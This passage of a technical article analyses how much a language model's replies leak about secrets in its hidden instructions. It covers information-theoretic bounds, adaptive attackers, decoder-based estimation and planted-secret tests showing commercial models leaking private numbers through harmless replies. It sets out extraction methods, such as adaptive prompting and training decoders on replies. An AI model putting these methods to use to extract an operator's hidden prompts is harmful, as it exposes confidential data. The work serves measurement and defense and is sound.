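For the yes/no secret, the minimum is at λ = 1/2, and the Chernoff information is −log₂(2√(0.6 × 0.4)), or about 0.029 bits. In the long run, the remaining uncertainty therefore halves about every 34 replies. It would halve every 1.4 replies if the replies were right 90% of the time, and about every 3,500 if they were right 51% of the time. A defense that makes replies less reliable can greatly increase the number of queries an attacker needs.

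When a secret has many possible values, the two values that produce the most similar replies limit how fast an attacker can identify it. Suppose three of the shop's possible refund policies produce very different replies, and a fourth produces almost the same replies as the third. The attacker soon learns whether the policy is one of the last two. If it is, the attacker uses most of the queries to tell those two apart.

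Repeated queries cannot distinguish some pairs of secrets. If the attacker only asks whether a 450-dollar refund would go through, the eight ceilings from 50 to 400 dollars all produce the same replies, and so do the eight from 450 up. Taylor and colleagues merge such secrets into groups. The leakage then levels off at the entropy of the groups, here 1 bit out of 4, until the attacker asks a question that distinguishes secrets within a group.

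The theorem assumes that a chatbot's replies are independent once the secret is fixed. This is plausible across new conversations but not within a single one, where the model's input includes its earlier answers. The theorem also describes leakage for large n, and Wu and colleagues report that their upper and lower bounds are often far apart for moderate numbers of observations. For 25 or 100 replies, it is therefore better to calculate the leakage directly, as in the table.

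Leakage rises steadily only on average. Taylor and colleagues describe a survey about criminal records in which half the participants have a record and the survey switches the published answer with probability 1/6. Someone who sees "no" becomes 5/6 sure that the participant has no record. If a second, independently switched answer is "yes", their certainty falls back to 50%. An operator who measures pointwise leakage in a single conversation may therefore see it fall as well as rise.

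### Fresh noise and reused noise

The majority vote works because errors are independent from one reply to the next. If the assistant tossed its coin once and gave the same answer every time, the attacker's accuracy would stay at 60% however many queries it made.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*, measured this difference in a related setting, where the attacker is the provider running the model and the secrets are in the customers' messages. A small firm wants pricing advice without revealing its real prices and costs, so its software disguises the numbers before sending them, for example by multiplying them all by a random key. The provider knows how the disguise works and has general statistics for the industry, but doesn't know the key. It can link all the queries from one account.

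Real firms' costs are not public, so Li and colleagues generated synthetic firms. Sixty firms each asked 16 questions about the same figures, and the team repeated the experiment with three sets of random keys. The attacker's estimate counted as a hit if it was within 10% of a product's unit cost or within 5 percentage points of its profit margin. Guesses based on the industry statistics alone were hits 15% of the time for costs and 20% for margins.

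| Disguise | Attacker's target | Hits after 1 query | After 16, fresh randomness | After 16, reused randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random multiplier for all prices and costs | Unit cost | 27.8% | 68.9% | 36.7% |
| A separate multiplier for each number | Unit cost | 18.9% | 57.2% | 18.9% |
| Random substitutes that keep the numbers in order | Margin | 23.9% | 53.9% | 24.4% |
| Random noise, least noisy setting | Margin | 18.9% | 51.1% | Not tested |

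The samples are so small that the rise from 27.8% to 36.7% with a reused multiplier could be due to chance. The gains shown in the table for fresh randomness are too large to be due to chance.

It is easy to see why new keys help the attacker. Suppose the multiplier lies between 0.1 and 10, and a price of 20 dollars first appears as 60. The true price could be anything from 6 to 600. The next query uses a new key and shows 5, which means that the price is between 0.50 and 50 dollars. Together the two queries leave only the range from 6 to 50. Li and colleagues prove that, for keys spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between a and b, the logarithm of the price lies in an interval whose expected width after n queries is

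$$\frac{2\ln(b/a)}{n+1}.$$

If keys lie between 0.1 and 10 and each query uses a new one, the largest possible value is 100 times the smallest after one query, and typically about 1.7 times the smallest after sixteen. If the key were reused, every query would return 60 and the range would stay at 6 to 600.

If the key is reused, the attacker can learn no more than one complete, undistorted view of the disguised numbers contains. That can still be too much. For example, a shared multiplier cancels out of the profit margin, so the first query reveals every margin whether or not the key is fresh. Fresh randomness is harmless in some designs, such as those where the substitutes depend only on the order of the numbers. Any number of queries then reveals only that order.

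All these figures come from simulated firms, and a cleverer attacker might do better, but the main lesson for a tester doesn't depend on the exact percentages. A one-prompt test would have passed three of the four kinds of disguise, because in a single prompt they kept the attacker within 5 percentage points of guessing margins from the industry statistics.

A language model normally uses fresh randomness for each reply. An assistant could instead store its first reply to a question and repeat it to anyone who asks the same question, but an attacker can reword the question. Unless the stored reply also covers the new wording, the assistant will generate another reply with fresh randomness.

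### Attackers who adapt

So far, the attacker has followed a fixed list of questions. Boreale and Pampaloni (2015), in *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, work out how much an attacker can gain by instead choosing each question based on earlier answers. They assume a stateless system, in which each answer depends only on the secret, the current question and chance. A chatbot fits that description if the attacker opens a new conversation for every question and the product keeps no memory between conversations.

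Boreale and Pampaloni prove that a fixed list of m × n queries always leaks at least as much as an adaptive attacker can learn from n queries, each chosen from a set of m. The list contains each of the m queries n times, so it includes every query the adaptive attacker could have sent, and the order doesn't matter in a stateless system. If the system answers without randomness, repeating a query reveals nothing new, so a list of m queries is enough.

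The refund ceiling meets this last bound exactly. An adaptive attacker needs four accurate answers to find it. A fixed list must contain all 15 amounts from 100 to 800 dollars, because only one question can separate each pair of neighboring ceilings. For example, only a question about 300 dollars can separate a ceiling of 250 from a ceiling of 300. The adaptive attacker's decision tree consists of the same 15 questions.

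Boreale and Pampaloni also give a more extreme example. Someone writes a secret bit on paper and puts it in one of N envelopes. Every other envelope contains a note with the number of the right one. An adaptive attacker needs to open at most two envelopes, while one who ignores the notes may have to open nearly all of them. Hidden instructions probably contain many similar clues. A reply that mentions an internal tool or a section heading reveals little by itself, but the attacker can use it to decide what to ask about next.

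With unlimited queries, adaptive and fixed strategies reach the same maximum leakage, which depends only on which secrets the attacker can tell apart using the replies. Adaptivity only changes how quickly the attacker reaches that maximum. This is reassuring for a database that accepts a few dozen kinds of query, since testing fixed lists may be enough, but much less so for a chatbot, where m is the number of different messages a person could type.

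In principle, a tester can calculate the best adaptive attack by working backwards from the last query. Let V_k(p) be the most that k queries can leak to an attacker whose current probabilities are p. Then

$$V_k(p)=\max_q\Big[I_q(p)+\sum_y p_q(y)\,V_{k-1}(p^{q,y})\Big],$$

where I_q(p) is the immediate leakage from query q, p_q(y) is the chance of reply y, and p^{q,y} is the attacker's posterior after that reply. The formula shows why a greedy attacker, who always picks the query with the largest immediate leakage, may not be the best one: a query can be worth sending for the follow-up it makes possible. But the number of branches multiplies with every step, and Boreale and Pampaloni show that even finding out whether a single query leaks anything can be computationally intractable when a compact formula describes a huge set of possible queries. Nobody can do this calculation for a language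 model over all possible messages.

Testers can only try particular adaptive attacks, so their results give a minimum for what the best attacker could do. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, prompts that built on the digits already recovered raised full recovery of Claude Opus's secret from 44% to 82%, though the gain varied by model.

### When single-query tests understate the total

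For fixed queries, the single-reply figures add up to at least the true total. Adaptive queries can break this rule. Suppose the shop has one of four equally likely refund policies, two strict and two lenient, and the attacker can ask three questions:

- Question A gets a reply that says whether the policy is strict or lenient, with an 11% chance of error.
- Question B distinguishes the two strict policies perfectly. If the policy is lenient, the reply is a coin toss.
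- Question C does the same for the two lenient policies, and the reply is a coin toss if the policy is strict.

If all four policies are equally likely, a tester who measures each question separately finds that each question leaks 0.5 bits. Two questions would then seem to leak at most 1 bit together.

An adaptive attacker asks question A first, then B if the reply points to a strict policy and C otherwise. The follow-up question matches the policy 89% of the time, so it leaks 0.89 bits instead of 0.5, for a total of 1.39 bits. The attacker names the right policy 89% of the time, compared with 67% for the best fixed pair of questions.

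The chain rule still holds, but leakage measured under the starting prior doesn't apply to an attacker who has already updated that prior. Question B could always leak 1 bit to someone who knew that the policy was strict. One remedy is to measure each query under the prior that maximizes its mutual information. The sum of these maxima is a safe upper bound on the total leakage. Here, 0.5 bits for A plus 1 bit for B gives 1.5 bits, which is more than the actual 1.39.

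Maximal leakage avoids the problem because it depends on the prior only through the list of possible secrets. Let L* be the maximal leakage of the worst single query. For a stateless model, and with each query qᵢ free to depend on all the earlier replies,

$$\sum_{y_1,\dots,y_n}\max_s\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid s,q_i)\;\le\;\sum_{y_1,\dots,y_n}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\max_s p(y_i\mid s,q_i)\;\le\;2^{nL^*}.$$

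The first step uses a separate worst-case secret for each reply, which cannot decrease the sum. The second step sums over the possible last replies, which contribute a factor of at most 2^(L*) whatever the last query was, and then does the same for each earlier reply. The product of the n factors is at most 2^(nL*), so its logarithm, the maximal leakage of n replies, is at most nL*.

In the example, A has a maximal leakage of 0.83 bits, and B and C have 1 bit each. A and one follow-up can therefore leak at most 1.83 bits, which limits the increase in the chance of guessing the policy to a factor of 3.56. The adaptive attacker reaches this bound, raising the chance from 25% to 89%.

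Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019), in *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage*, prove a more general version in which each step may also depend on everything that came before. They study researchers who keep testing new hypotheses on the same data, but the same mathematics applies to a long conversation. If step i leaks at most kᵢ for every possible history, the whole sequence leaks at most the sum of the kᵢ. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (2024) proves a similar rule for when the tester specifies in advance which fact is secret.

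The condition "for every possible history" is demanding. A model that refuses a question in a new conversation may answer it after twenty friendly messages, so the tester has to use the history that produces the most leakage. The bound is also loose. In the 60% example, each reply has a maximal leakage of 0.26 bits, so the sum passes 1 bit after four replies, even though they are far from revealing the secret. The bound is most useful when the leakage per reply is tiny or there are few replies.

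### Testing "Bits Leaked per Query"

Kaneko and Baldwin wanted a simple rule that would convert leakage per reply into the number of queries an attacker needs. Their theorem concerns a target property T, which could be a yes/no fact or an entire hidden prompt. Let I_max be the most information about T, in bits, that the reply to any single query can carry. The theorem states that every attacker, adaptive or not, who wants an error rate of at most ε must send at least

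$$N_{\min}(\varepsilon)\ge\frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I_{\max}}$$

queries. Doubling the leakage would halve the minimum number of queries, while a much smaller error rate would cost the attacker only a little more.

The theorem is false as stated. Suppose T is a secret that is equally likely to be yes or no, and the model always answers truthfully. One reply carries 1 bit and reveals T with no error, but the formula gives a minimum of ten queries for an error rate of 1 in 1,024.

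The formula log₂(1/ε)/I also fails as a minimum number of queries when replies are noisy. In the 60% example, a majority vote over 25 replies is wrong about 15% of the time, but the formula gives a minimum of 93 replies for that error rate. A majority vote over 101 replies has a 2% error rate, for which the formula gives a minimum of 192. In this example, log₂(1/ε)/I queries are always enough, because the Chernoff information is slightly larger than the mutual information. An operator who read that number as a minimum would overestimate how long the secret could last.

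The error is in the last steps of the proof. By Fano's inequality, which relates information to error rates, the total leakage is at least the entropy of T minus a term for the uncertainty that the permitted errors leave. Kaneko and Baldwin show that this term is less than log₂(1/ε) and then conclude that the leakage is at least log₂(1/ε), which doesn't follow. For a yes/no secret with equal odds, the inequality requires at most 1 bit of leakage, however small ε is.

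An earlier step in the proof has the same problem that the refund policies example showed. To cover adaptive attackers, the proof assumes that n replies leak at most n times I_max, with I_max measured under the starting prior. For questions A, B and C, this would limit the leakage from two replies to 1 bit, but the adaptive attacker learns 1.39 bits.

The paper also contains a version of the bound for secrets with many values, and this one survives for queries fixed in advance. If T has K equally likely values and each reply leaks at most I bits, then

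$$N\ge\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K-1}{I}.$$

An attacker with a fixed list of queries needs at least 34 of them to recover a random six-digit code with a 10% error rate, if each reply leaks at most 0.5 bits. For the formula to also cover attackers who choose each query based on earlier replies, I must be the largest leakage per reply under any prior. For a yes/no secret, the numerator is negative, so the formula doesn't guarantee any minimum number of queries, which is correct for a model that might answer truthfully.

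The problems with the proof do not affect the experiments. Kaneko and Baldwin tested seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2, and two versions of Llama 4. They compared the four views described earlier. The attacks tried to extract system prompts, obtain harmful answers, or recover material that a model had been trained to forget. A system prompt attack succeeded if it reached the 0.80 ROUGE-L cutoff, and each attack could use up to 2,000 queries.

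They then plotted the number of queries against the estimated bits per query, both on logarithmic scales. If the number of queries is inversely proportional to the leakage, the points should fall on a line with a slope of −1. For adaptive attacks, the average slopes for the seven models were between −0.97 and −1.03. For attacks that simply paraphrased a fixed set of requests, they ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, which means that extra leakage did little to speed up the attack. The experiment's design partly explains this difference, because the paraphrasing attacks ignored token probabilities even when the model supplied them.

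The bits in these plots, though, measure information about whether an attack succeeded, not about the hidden prompt. A yes/no success label can hold at most 1 bit, while a 500-word prompt can hold hundreds. The estimates also come from a type of estimator that gives only lower bounds.

The slopes are therefore good evidence that adaptive attacks need fewer queries when the output contains more information about whether they are working. This makes the method useful for comparing settings, such as estimating how many more queries an attack would need if a service stopped returning token probabilities. To find out how much of the prompt those queries would reveal, the operator would have to measure leakage about a secret chosen from the prompt itself.

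## Estimating leakage from a running model

The calculations so far began with a known channel, such as a table of how likely each reply is under each refund ceiling. Nobody can write out that table for a language model. An operator can only sample from it, by giving the model a secret, sending a query and recording the reply. But the operator can choose the secrets and repeat this thousands of times, which is enough to put a lower bound on how much the replies leak.

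### The planted-secret procedure

The test has seven steps:

1. Draw secrets at random from a list written in advance, such as all four-digit codes, so that their entropy is known exactly.
2. Plant each one in its own copy of the hidden instruction and change nothing else.
3. Fix the queries, the number of replies per secret, and what the attacker can see.
4. Collect the replies, using a new conversation for each unless the test is about long conversations.
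5. Divide the secrets into training, validation and test sets. All the replies about one planted secret go into the same set.
6. Train a decoder on the training set, and use the validation set to choose between decoders, queries and settings.
7. Score the chosen decoder once on the test set, for several numbers of replies, and report each result with a confidence interval.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* is a large example. For each model and secret length, the team drew 1,000 random numbers, collected ten replies per number for each prompt, and divided the numbers 80/10/10. Most of their decoders were language models with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to read a reply and output a probability for each digit in each position.

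A real attacker can follow the same steps. Anyone who knows which model a product uses can rent it, write a hidden instruction with known secrets, and train a decoder before sending the product any queries. The operator sees none of this preparation, which can also be cheap. At August 2026 prices, 10,000 replies about two-digit secrets cost $3.47 from the cheapest of six models and $522.70 from the most expensive, which wrote about eight times as much reasoning as visible text.

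To check whether they had enough data, the team retrained their decoders on different numbers of secrets. For two-digit secrets, the successful decoders stopped improving at 200 to 400 training secrets. If a decoder is still improving when the data runs out, its leakage figure is probably too low.

### Why counting replies fails

The simplest way to estimate a channel is to count how often each reply occurs. If the assistant sends a certain reply 30 times in 100 when the ceiling is 200 dollars, that reply's probability under that ceiling is about 30%. Counting works for an assistant with three stock answers, but a language model rarely writes the same paragraph twice. Even a 20-word reply drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words could take 10^60 forms.

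With so many possible replies, counting can underestimate or overestimate leakage. If the tester scores the counts on new replies, almost none of those replies are in the table, so the tester can only guess from the prior and the model seems to leak nothing. If the tester instead calculates leakage from the original counts, each reply has occurred only once, with one secret, so it seems to identify that secret perfectly.

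*F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) gives an example of overestimation, using a system that disguises people's map locations and has 115,600 possible outputs. At the noisiest setting, an existing tool based on counting estimated a min-entropy leakage of 2.59 bits, but the true figure was 1.99.

Collecting more data is not a practical solution. Issa and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed to estimate maximal leakage grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs. It also grows as the rarest secret becomes less likely, and without a known lower bound on that probability, no number of samples is enough. Testers who plant the secrets themselves can set this lower bound, but they don't reduce the number of possible replies.

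### Classifiers instead of counts

Cherubin and colleagues estimate the Bayes risk, the error rate of the best possible guesser, which equals one minus the guessing probability V(S | Y). Their simplest classifier finds the training output most similar to the new one and guesses the secret that produced it. A variant takes a vote among the k most similar outputs, where k grows slowly with the amount of data. Both can make an informed guess about an output that never occurred in training. No classifier's true error rate can be lower than the Bayes risk, so a classifier's true success rate is a lower bound on the best attacker's.

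The advantage of nearest-neighbor estimation over counting depends on whether similar outputs tend to come from the same secret. In one simulated system with 100 secrets and 10,000 outputs, the nearest-neighbor estimate came within 5% of the true error rate after 333 examples, while counting needed 35,016. With noisier outputs, the best nearest-neighbor method needed 68,058 examples and counting needed 152,904. In a system with a random channel table, the methods needed equally many examples. Cherubin and colleagues also built a system in which neighboring outputs always came from different secrets, and counting needed fewer examples there.

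No estimator is best for every system, and none can guarantee its accuracy from a limited sample. Cherubin and colleagues therefore run several and use the one that converges fastest. For text, the tester must also decide what makes two replies similar. In one experiment, *Inadvertent Context Leakage* compared replies by length, by 22 features of style, and by sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The most revealing comparison varied by model.

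F-BLEAU doesn't provide confidence intervals, which matters when leakage is small. Cherubin and colleagues reanalyzed about 1,000 response times from electronic passports, where an attacker tries to tell whether two readings come from the same passport. In two cases where the older tool found no evidence of leakage, they estimated error rates of 49% and 46%, compared with 50% for guessing, and concluded that both leaked. But with 1,000 examples, chance alone can easily move an error rate by a percentage point or two, so the 49% is not evidence of a leak.

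*Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (Romanelli, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to attackers who get partial credit. Most gain functions jump between values, so a neural network can't learn to maximize them directly. Romanelli and colleagues change the training data instead. For each secret s and reply y, and for every possible guess w, they add g(w, s) copies of y labeled w. An ordinary classifier that learns to predict the most common label will then choose the guess with the highest expected gain.

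The earlier gain function gave full marks for the right refund ceiling and half marks for the next one up or down. Doubling the scores makes them whole numbers, so a "let me check" from an assistant with a 200-dollar ceiling becomes four training examples: two labeled 200, one labeled 100 and one labeled 400. The tester trains the classifier on these copies but scores it on unaltered test data with the original gain function.

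When large gains would make the training set enormous, a tester who controls the system can draw a guess at random, then draw a secret for which that guess would score well, and label the resulting reply with the guess. This keeps the data small but adds noise.

Romanelli and colleagues ran four experiments. In one, with 10 secrets, 16,000 outputs and an attacker who gets two guesses, the true chance of success was 89.2%. They trained on 10,000 to 50,000 examples, and their estimates were much more accurate than those from counting. Counting did about as well where there were only a few hundred outputs. They also warn that the method can miss a rare output that would greatly benefit the attacker, because it may never appear in the training data. An example is a reply that prints the staff code once in 100,000 conversations.

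### From cross-entropy to a minimum leakage

Accuracy counts only the decoder's best guess. A decoder that also outputs probabilities gives a figure for mutual information. Let q(s | y) be the probability that it assigns to secret s after reading reply y. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(s | y) for the true secret, so it is low when the decoder gives the truth a high probability. It splits into two parts:

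$$\mathrm{CE}(q)=-\sum_{s,y}p(s,y)\log_2 q(s\mid y)=H(S\mid Y)+\sum_y p(y)\sum_s p(s\mid y)\log_2\frac{p(s\mid y)}{q(s\mid y)}.$$

The last term measures how far the decoder's probabilities are from the true posterior. It is never negative, and is zero only if they match exactly. The cross-entropy is therefore at least H(S | Y), and subtracting both from H(S) gives

$$H(S)-\mathrm{CE}(q)\;\le\;H(S)-H(S\mid Y)=I(S;Y).$$

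The entropy of the secret, H(S), minus the decoder's cross-entropy is a lower bound on the true mutual information. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, credit this bound to Barber and Agakov and note that it is often unusable because H(S) is unknown, but a tester who draws the secrets at random knows H(S).

Poorly chosen probabilities can waste much of the bound. Consider again the assistant that answers the 450-dollar question accurately nine times in ten, which leaks 0.53 bits about a 4-bit ceiling. Here are three decoders that differ only in how reliable they assume the answer to be:

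| Assumed reliability | Cross-entropy | Leakage shown |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 99% | 3.68 bits | 0.32 bits |
| 99.99% | 4.33 bits | −0.33 bits |

All three rank the ceilings in the same order. The negative figure means that the last decoder is overconfident, which the tester can correct by adjusting its probabilities on the validation set. Overconfidence also occurs in practice. For one model, a decoder in *Inadvertent Context Leakage* scored between 10.65 and 11.52 bits on two-digit secrets, worse than the 6.64 bits it would have scored by giving every number the same probability.

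A decoder's score gives only a lower bound on leakage, so a bad score doesn't show that the model is safe. Suppose a model ends every reply with its secret code written backwards, and the decoder ignores the reply and gives all codes the same probability. The decoder's cross-entropy equals H(S), so the lower bound is zero, even though anyone who noticed the pattern could read the code.

An operator who runs the model can sometimes do better than a decoder. The probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities, so the operator can calculate it under each of the 16 possible refund ceilings and apply Bayes' rule. The result is the true posterior over the ceilings, and no decoder could extract more information about the ceiling from that reply.

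When there are too many secrets to try them all, a tester can use a method from Poole and colleagues to bound the leakage from both sides with a random sample of K secrets. The tester compares the probability of each reply under the secret that produced it with the reply's average probability under the sampled secrets. On average, the result is a lower bound on mutual information if the sample includes the secret that produced the reply, and an upper bound if it leaves that secret out. The upper bound can be very loose when few of the sampled secrets could have produced the reply. The probabilities must be calculated with the same randomness settings as the real product. This is much harder if the model writes hidden reasoning first, because many lines of reasoning could lead to the same reply.

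### MINE and InfoNCE

If the secret is the wording of real prompts, nobody knows H(S). MINE and InfoNCE are estimators for this situation, and Kaneko and Baldwin used estimators of the same family. Both train a critic, a neural network f(s, y) that learns to give high scores to secrets and replies that belong together and low scores to mismatched pairs. A critic is a decoder in another form:

$$q(s\mid y)=\frac{p(s)\,e^{f(s,y)}}{Z(y)},\qquad Z(y)=\sum_s p(s)\,e^{f(s,y)}.$$

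When this q goes into the inequality above, the prior cancels out the unknown entropy. In nats, what remains is

$$I(S;Y)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[f(S,Y)]-\mathbb{E}[\ln Z(Y)].$$

The difficulty now is estimating Z. *MINE* (2018) replaces it with a single average over randomly mismatched pairs. A few rare pairs with very high scores can dominate that average, and if the sample misses them, the leakage estimate comes out too high. Poole and colleagues point out that MINE's estimates are therefore neither upper nor lower bounds. *ML-PWS* (2025), which estimates mutual information between time series, calls the large variance of neural estimators a well-understood limitation.

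InfoNCE measures how well the critic can pick the right secret for a reply out of K candidates:

$$I_{\mathrm{NCE}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{e^{f(s_1,y)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(s_j,y)}}\right]\le\ln K,$$

where s₁ is the true secret. On average this is a genuine lower bound on mutual information, but it can never exceed ln K. With 128 candidates the limit is 7 bits, so InfoNCE couldn't show that a four-digit code, which holds 13.29 bits, had leaked completely.

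*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a limit that applies to every estimator of this kind. Suppose a method uses N samples to compute a lower bound on mutual information, and the bound is correct at least 99% of the time for any distribution. Then, with probability at least 96%, the bound is no larger than 2 ln N + 5 nats. That is about 27 bits for 1,000 samples and 47 bits for a million, while a long prompt can hold hundreds of bits.

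They also tested several estimators on simulated data with known mutual information, using 128 samples per training step. Each estimator had the best settings that they could find by checking against the right answer. The figures are in nats:

| True mutual information | MINE | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

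The last column shows their own proposal, which trains one model to predict the secret without the reply and another to predict it with the reply, then subtracts the second cross-entropy from the first. Each cross-entropy overestimates the entropy it stands for, so the difference could be too high or too low. With a planted secret, the entropy without the reply is known and only the cross-entropy with the reply needs estimating, which makes the result a true lower bound again. The limit of 2 ln N + 5 doesn't apply either, because it comes from not knowing the secret's entropy. Planting is therefore better whenever the secret can be planted.

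### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A tester plants 1,000 random four-digit codes and collects ten replies about each. The tester trains a decoder on 800 of the codes, tunes it on another 100, and tests it on the last 100. The entropy of a code is log₂ 10,000, or 13.29 bits.

| Replies per code | Codes recovered out of 100 | 95% interval for the success rate | Cross-entropy | Mutual information is at least |
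|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% | 12.6 bits | 0.7 ± 0.4 bits |
| 5 | 6 | 2.2% to 12.6% | 10.6 bits | 2.7 ± 0.7 bits |
| 10 | 12 | 6.4% to 20.0% | 9.1 bits | 4.2 ± 0.8 bits |

With ten replies, the decoder's success rate is 12%, compared with 0.01% for a blind guess. That is a 1,200-fold increase, or 10.2 bits of min-entropy leakage (interval 9.3 to 11.0 bits). This is much more than 4.2 bits because, as in Smith's System A, a few codes leak almost completely and most leak little.

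The intervals are based on 100 trials, not 1,000, because ten replies about the same code are not independent tests of the decoder. The ± figures come from how much the decoder's score varied between codes. For ten replies, the standard deviation was 4 bits and the standard error was 0.4 bits, so the 95% interval extends about two standard errors, or 0.8 bits, each way.

McAllester and Stratos give a more cautious interval that assumes nothing about the shape of the scores. If the decoder's score on any one code can't exceed F bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true cross-entropy is within

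$$F\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of the average over N test codes. To get a finite F, the tester can mix the decoder's probabilities with a 1% share of uniform guessing. No code then has a probability below one in a million, so F is 19.9 bits. At 95% confidence the margin is 2.7 bits, and the minimum leakage falls from 4.2 to 1.5 bits. The margin shrinks with the square root of N, so 10,000 test codes would reduce it to 0.27 bits.

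Suppose the decoder had recovered none of the 100 codes. If its true success rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^100, which is about 5% when p is 3%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that this attack succeeds less than about 3% of the time. But a 3% success rate is 300 times better than a blind guess, so min-entropy leakage of up to about 8 bits is still possible. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 test codes with no recoveries. Either limit applies only to the decoder, queries and number of replies tested.

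There can also be clear evidence of leakage with zero recoveries. For example, if the decoder had learned to rule out some first digits, its cross-entropy might be 12.3 bits with a margin of 0.3, which would mean that the replies leak at least 0.7 bits.

### Ways the estimate goes wrong

A decoder can seem more accurate than it is if the same secrets appear in training and testing. Whether this overlap is a mistake depends on the secret. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage*, every two-digit number in the test set had also occurred in training, which is realistic because an attacker can train on all 100 values. At four digits, only five of the 98 distinct test values had occurred in training, and at eight digits none had. But an attacker who wants the wording of a prompt can't train on that wording. If accuracy falls sharply when the tester keeps the test secrets out of training, the decoder has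 learned to recognize particular secrets rather than to read new ones.

When the secret is short, holding out whole values leaves very few to test on. A tenth of the two-digit numbers is only ten values, so the team repeated one such experiment with five different splits. In one case, the decoder recovered 54% of secrets on average, but the standard deviation between splits was 35 percentage points, so a result from a single split would have been unreliable.

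Choosing the best of many prompts on the test data also inflates the result. Suppose a tester tries 18 prompts that leak nothing, with 100 two-digit secrets for each. Blind guessing would recover one secret per prompt on average, but there is a 77% chance that at least one prompt recovers three or more. The apparent leak shrinks when the tester repeats the winning prompt on new secrets. *Inadvertent Context Leakage* reports its main figures as the best over 18 prompts and several decoders, so its weakest positive results may be slightly too high, but this effect is far too small to explain its strongest ones.

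A useful check on the whole process is to give each planted secret a random wrong label, retrain the decoder and repeat every step, including the choice of prompt. Any leakage still measured comes from an error in the test. With shuffled labels, the decoders in *Inadvertent Context Leakage* scored at most 0.02 above chance.

An unrealistic prior is harder to notice, because the test can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing. Real codes are often dates or repeated digits. To check for this, a tester can draw secrets from a realistic list and train a second decoder that sees no replies. If that decoder does much better than uniform guessing, part of the apparent leakage could be guessed without the replies. The planted text can be unrealistic too. *Inadvertent Context Leakage* found that, for several models, decoders recovered far fewer secrets when the number was one line in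 a cluttered memory file than when the instruction labeled it a secret code.

Finally, the provider may change the model during the test. On May 15, 2026, xAI retired two of the models in that study, and requests to the old names silently went to a different model, so the team left both out of its later experiments. If a decoder trains on replies from before such a change and is tested on replies from after it, it can miss real leakage. If the tester collects replies in order of the secret, the low codes can come from the old model and the high codes from the new one. The decoder can then tell them apart by style alone, which looks like leakage. Collecting replies in random order prevents this false result. Repeating a few fixed queries every day would reveal an update as a sudden change in the replies.

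## What planted-secret tests have found

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* reports the most detailed results from planted secrets. The researchers gave each of eight commercial models a random one-, two-, four- or eight-digit number and told it to keep the number private. They asked for the number outright 160 times, and the models refused every time. The decoders used only replies to harmless requests, such as a request for 20 random numbers, and still recovered many of the secrets.

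### What the decoders recovered

| Model | One digit: recovered | Two digits: uncertainty left, out of 6.64 bits | Two digits: leaked at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 0.54 bits | 6.10 bits |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2.06 bits | 4.58 bits |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 2.94 bits | 3.70 bits |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 3.09 bits | 3.55 bits |
| Grok 4 | 100% | 5.21 bits | 1.43 bits |
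| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99% | 6.52 bits | 0.12 bits |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37% | 6.62 bits | 0.02 bits |

The last column is the secret's entropy minus the decoder's cross-entropy, which is a lower bound on mutual information. The eighth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also leaked every one-digit secret.

When the secret was a four-digit number, the best decoders recovered all of it 82% of the time from Opus and 44% from Gemini Pro. A blind guess succeeds once in 10,000 tries, so the min-entropy leakage is 13.0 bits for Opus and 12.1 for Gemini Pro, out of a possible 13.3. Nearly doubling the attacker's success rate adds less than one bit. The 82% came from adaptive requests, which recovered only 23% of Gemini Pro's secrets, fewer than a fixed set of requests did.

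When the secret number had eight digits, no decoder reliably recovered all of it, but decoders guessed the first digit every time for Gemini Pro and 93% of the time for Flash-Lite. Knowing one digit for certain gives the attacker 3.3 of the number's 26.6 bits.

The team describes Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano as resistant, with no leakage for numbers of four or more digits. That is right for whole numbers but doubtful for individual digits. Decoders correctly guessed the first digit of an eight-digit number more than 30% of the time for seven of the eight models, which must include Grok 4.1 Fast, compared with 10% by chance.

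The replies date from April 2026. Newer models have superseded Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and xAI has retired both Grok models. The newest tests, from November 2026, mostly cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so it is unclear how much the current commercial models leak.

### When two figures for one model disagree

The gap between leakage estimates based on cross-entropy and those based on accuracy is even larger for Grok 4 than for Opus. The best decoder got 94.5% of the digits right in two-digit secrets, so it got the whole number right at least 89% of the time. That is about 6.5 bits of min-entropy leakage, but the cross-entropy estimate is only 1.43 bits.

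The decoder again gave its correct guesses too little probability. A tester could fix this without collecting more replies by making the decoder put 94.5% on its first choice for each digit and divide the rest among the other nine. If the decoder were as accurate on new secrets, the cross-entropy would fall to about 0.96 bits or less, and the minimum leakage would rise to about 5.7 bits. Underconfidence probably also explains why GPT-5.4 appears to leak less than Sonnet in the table, even though decoders got slightly more of GPT-5.4's digits right (99.5% against 98.5%).

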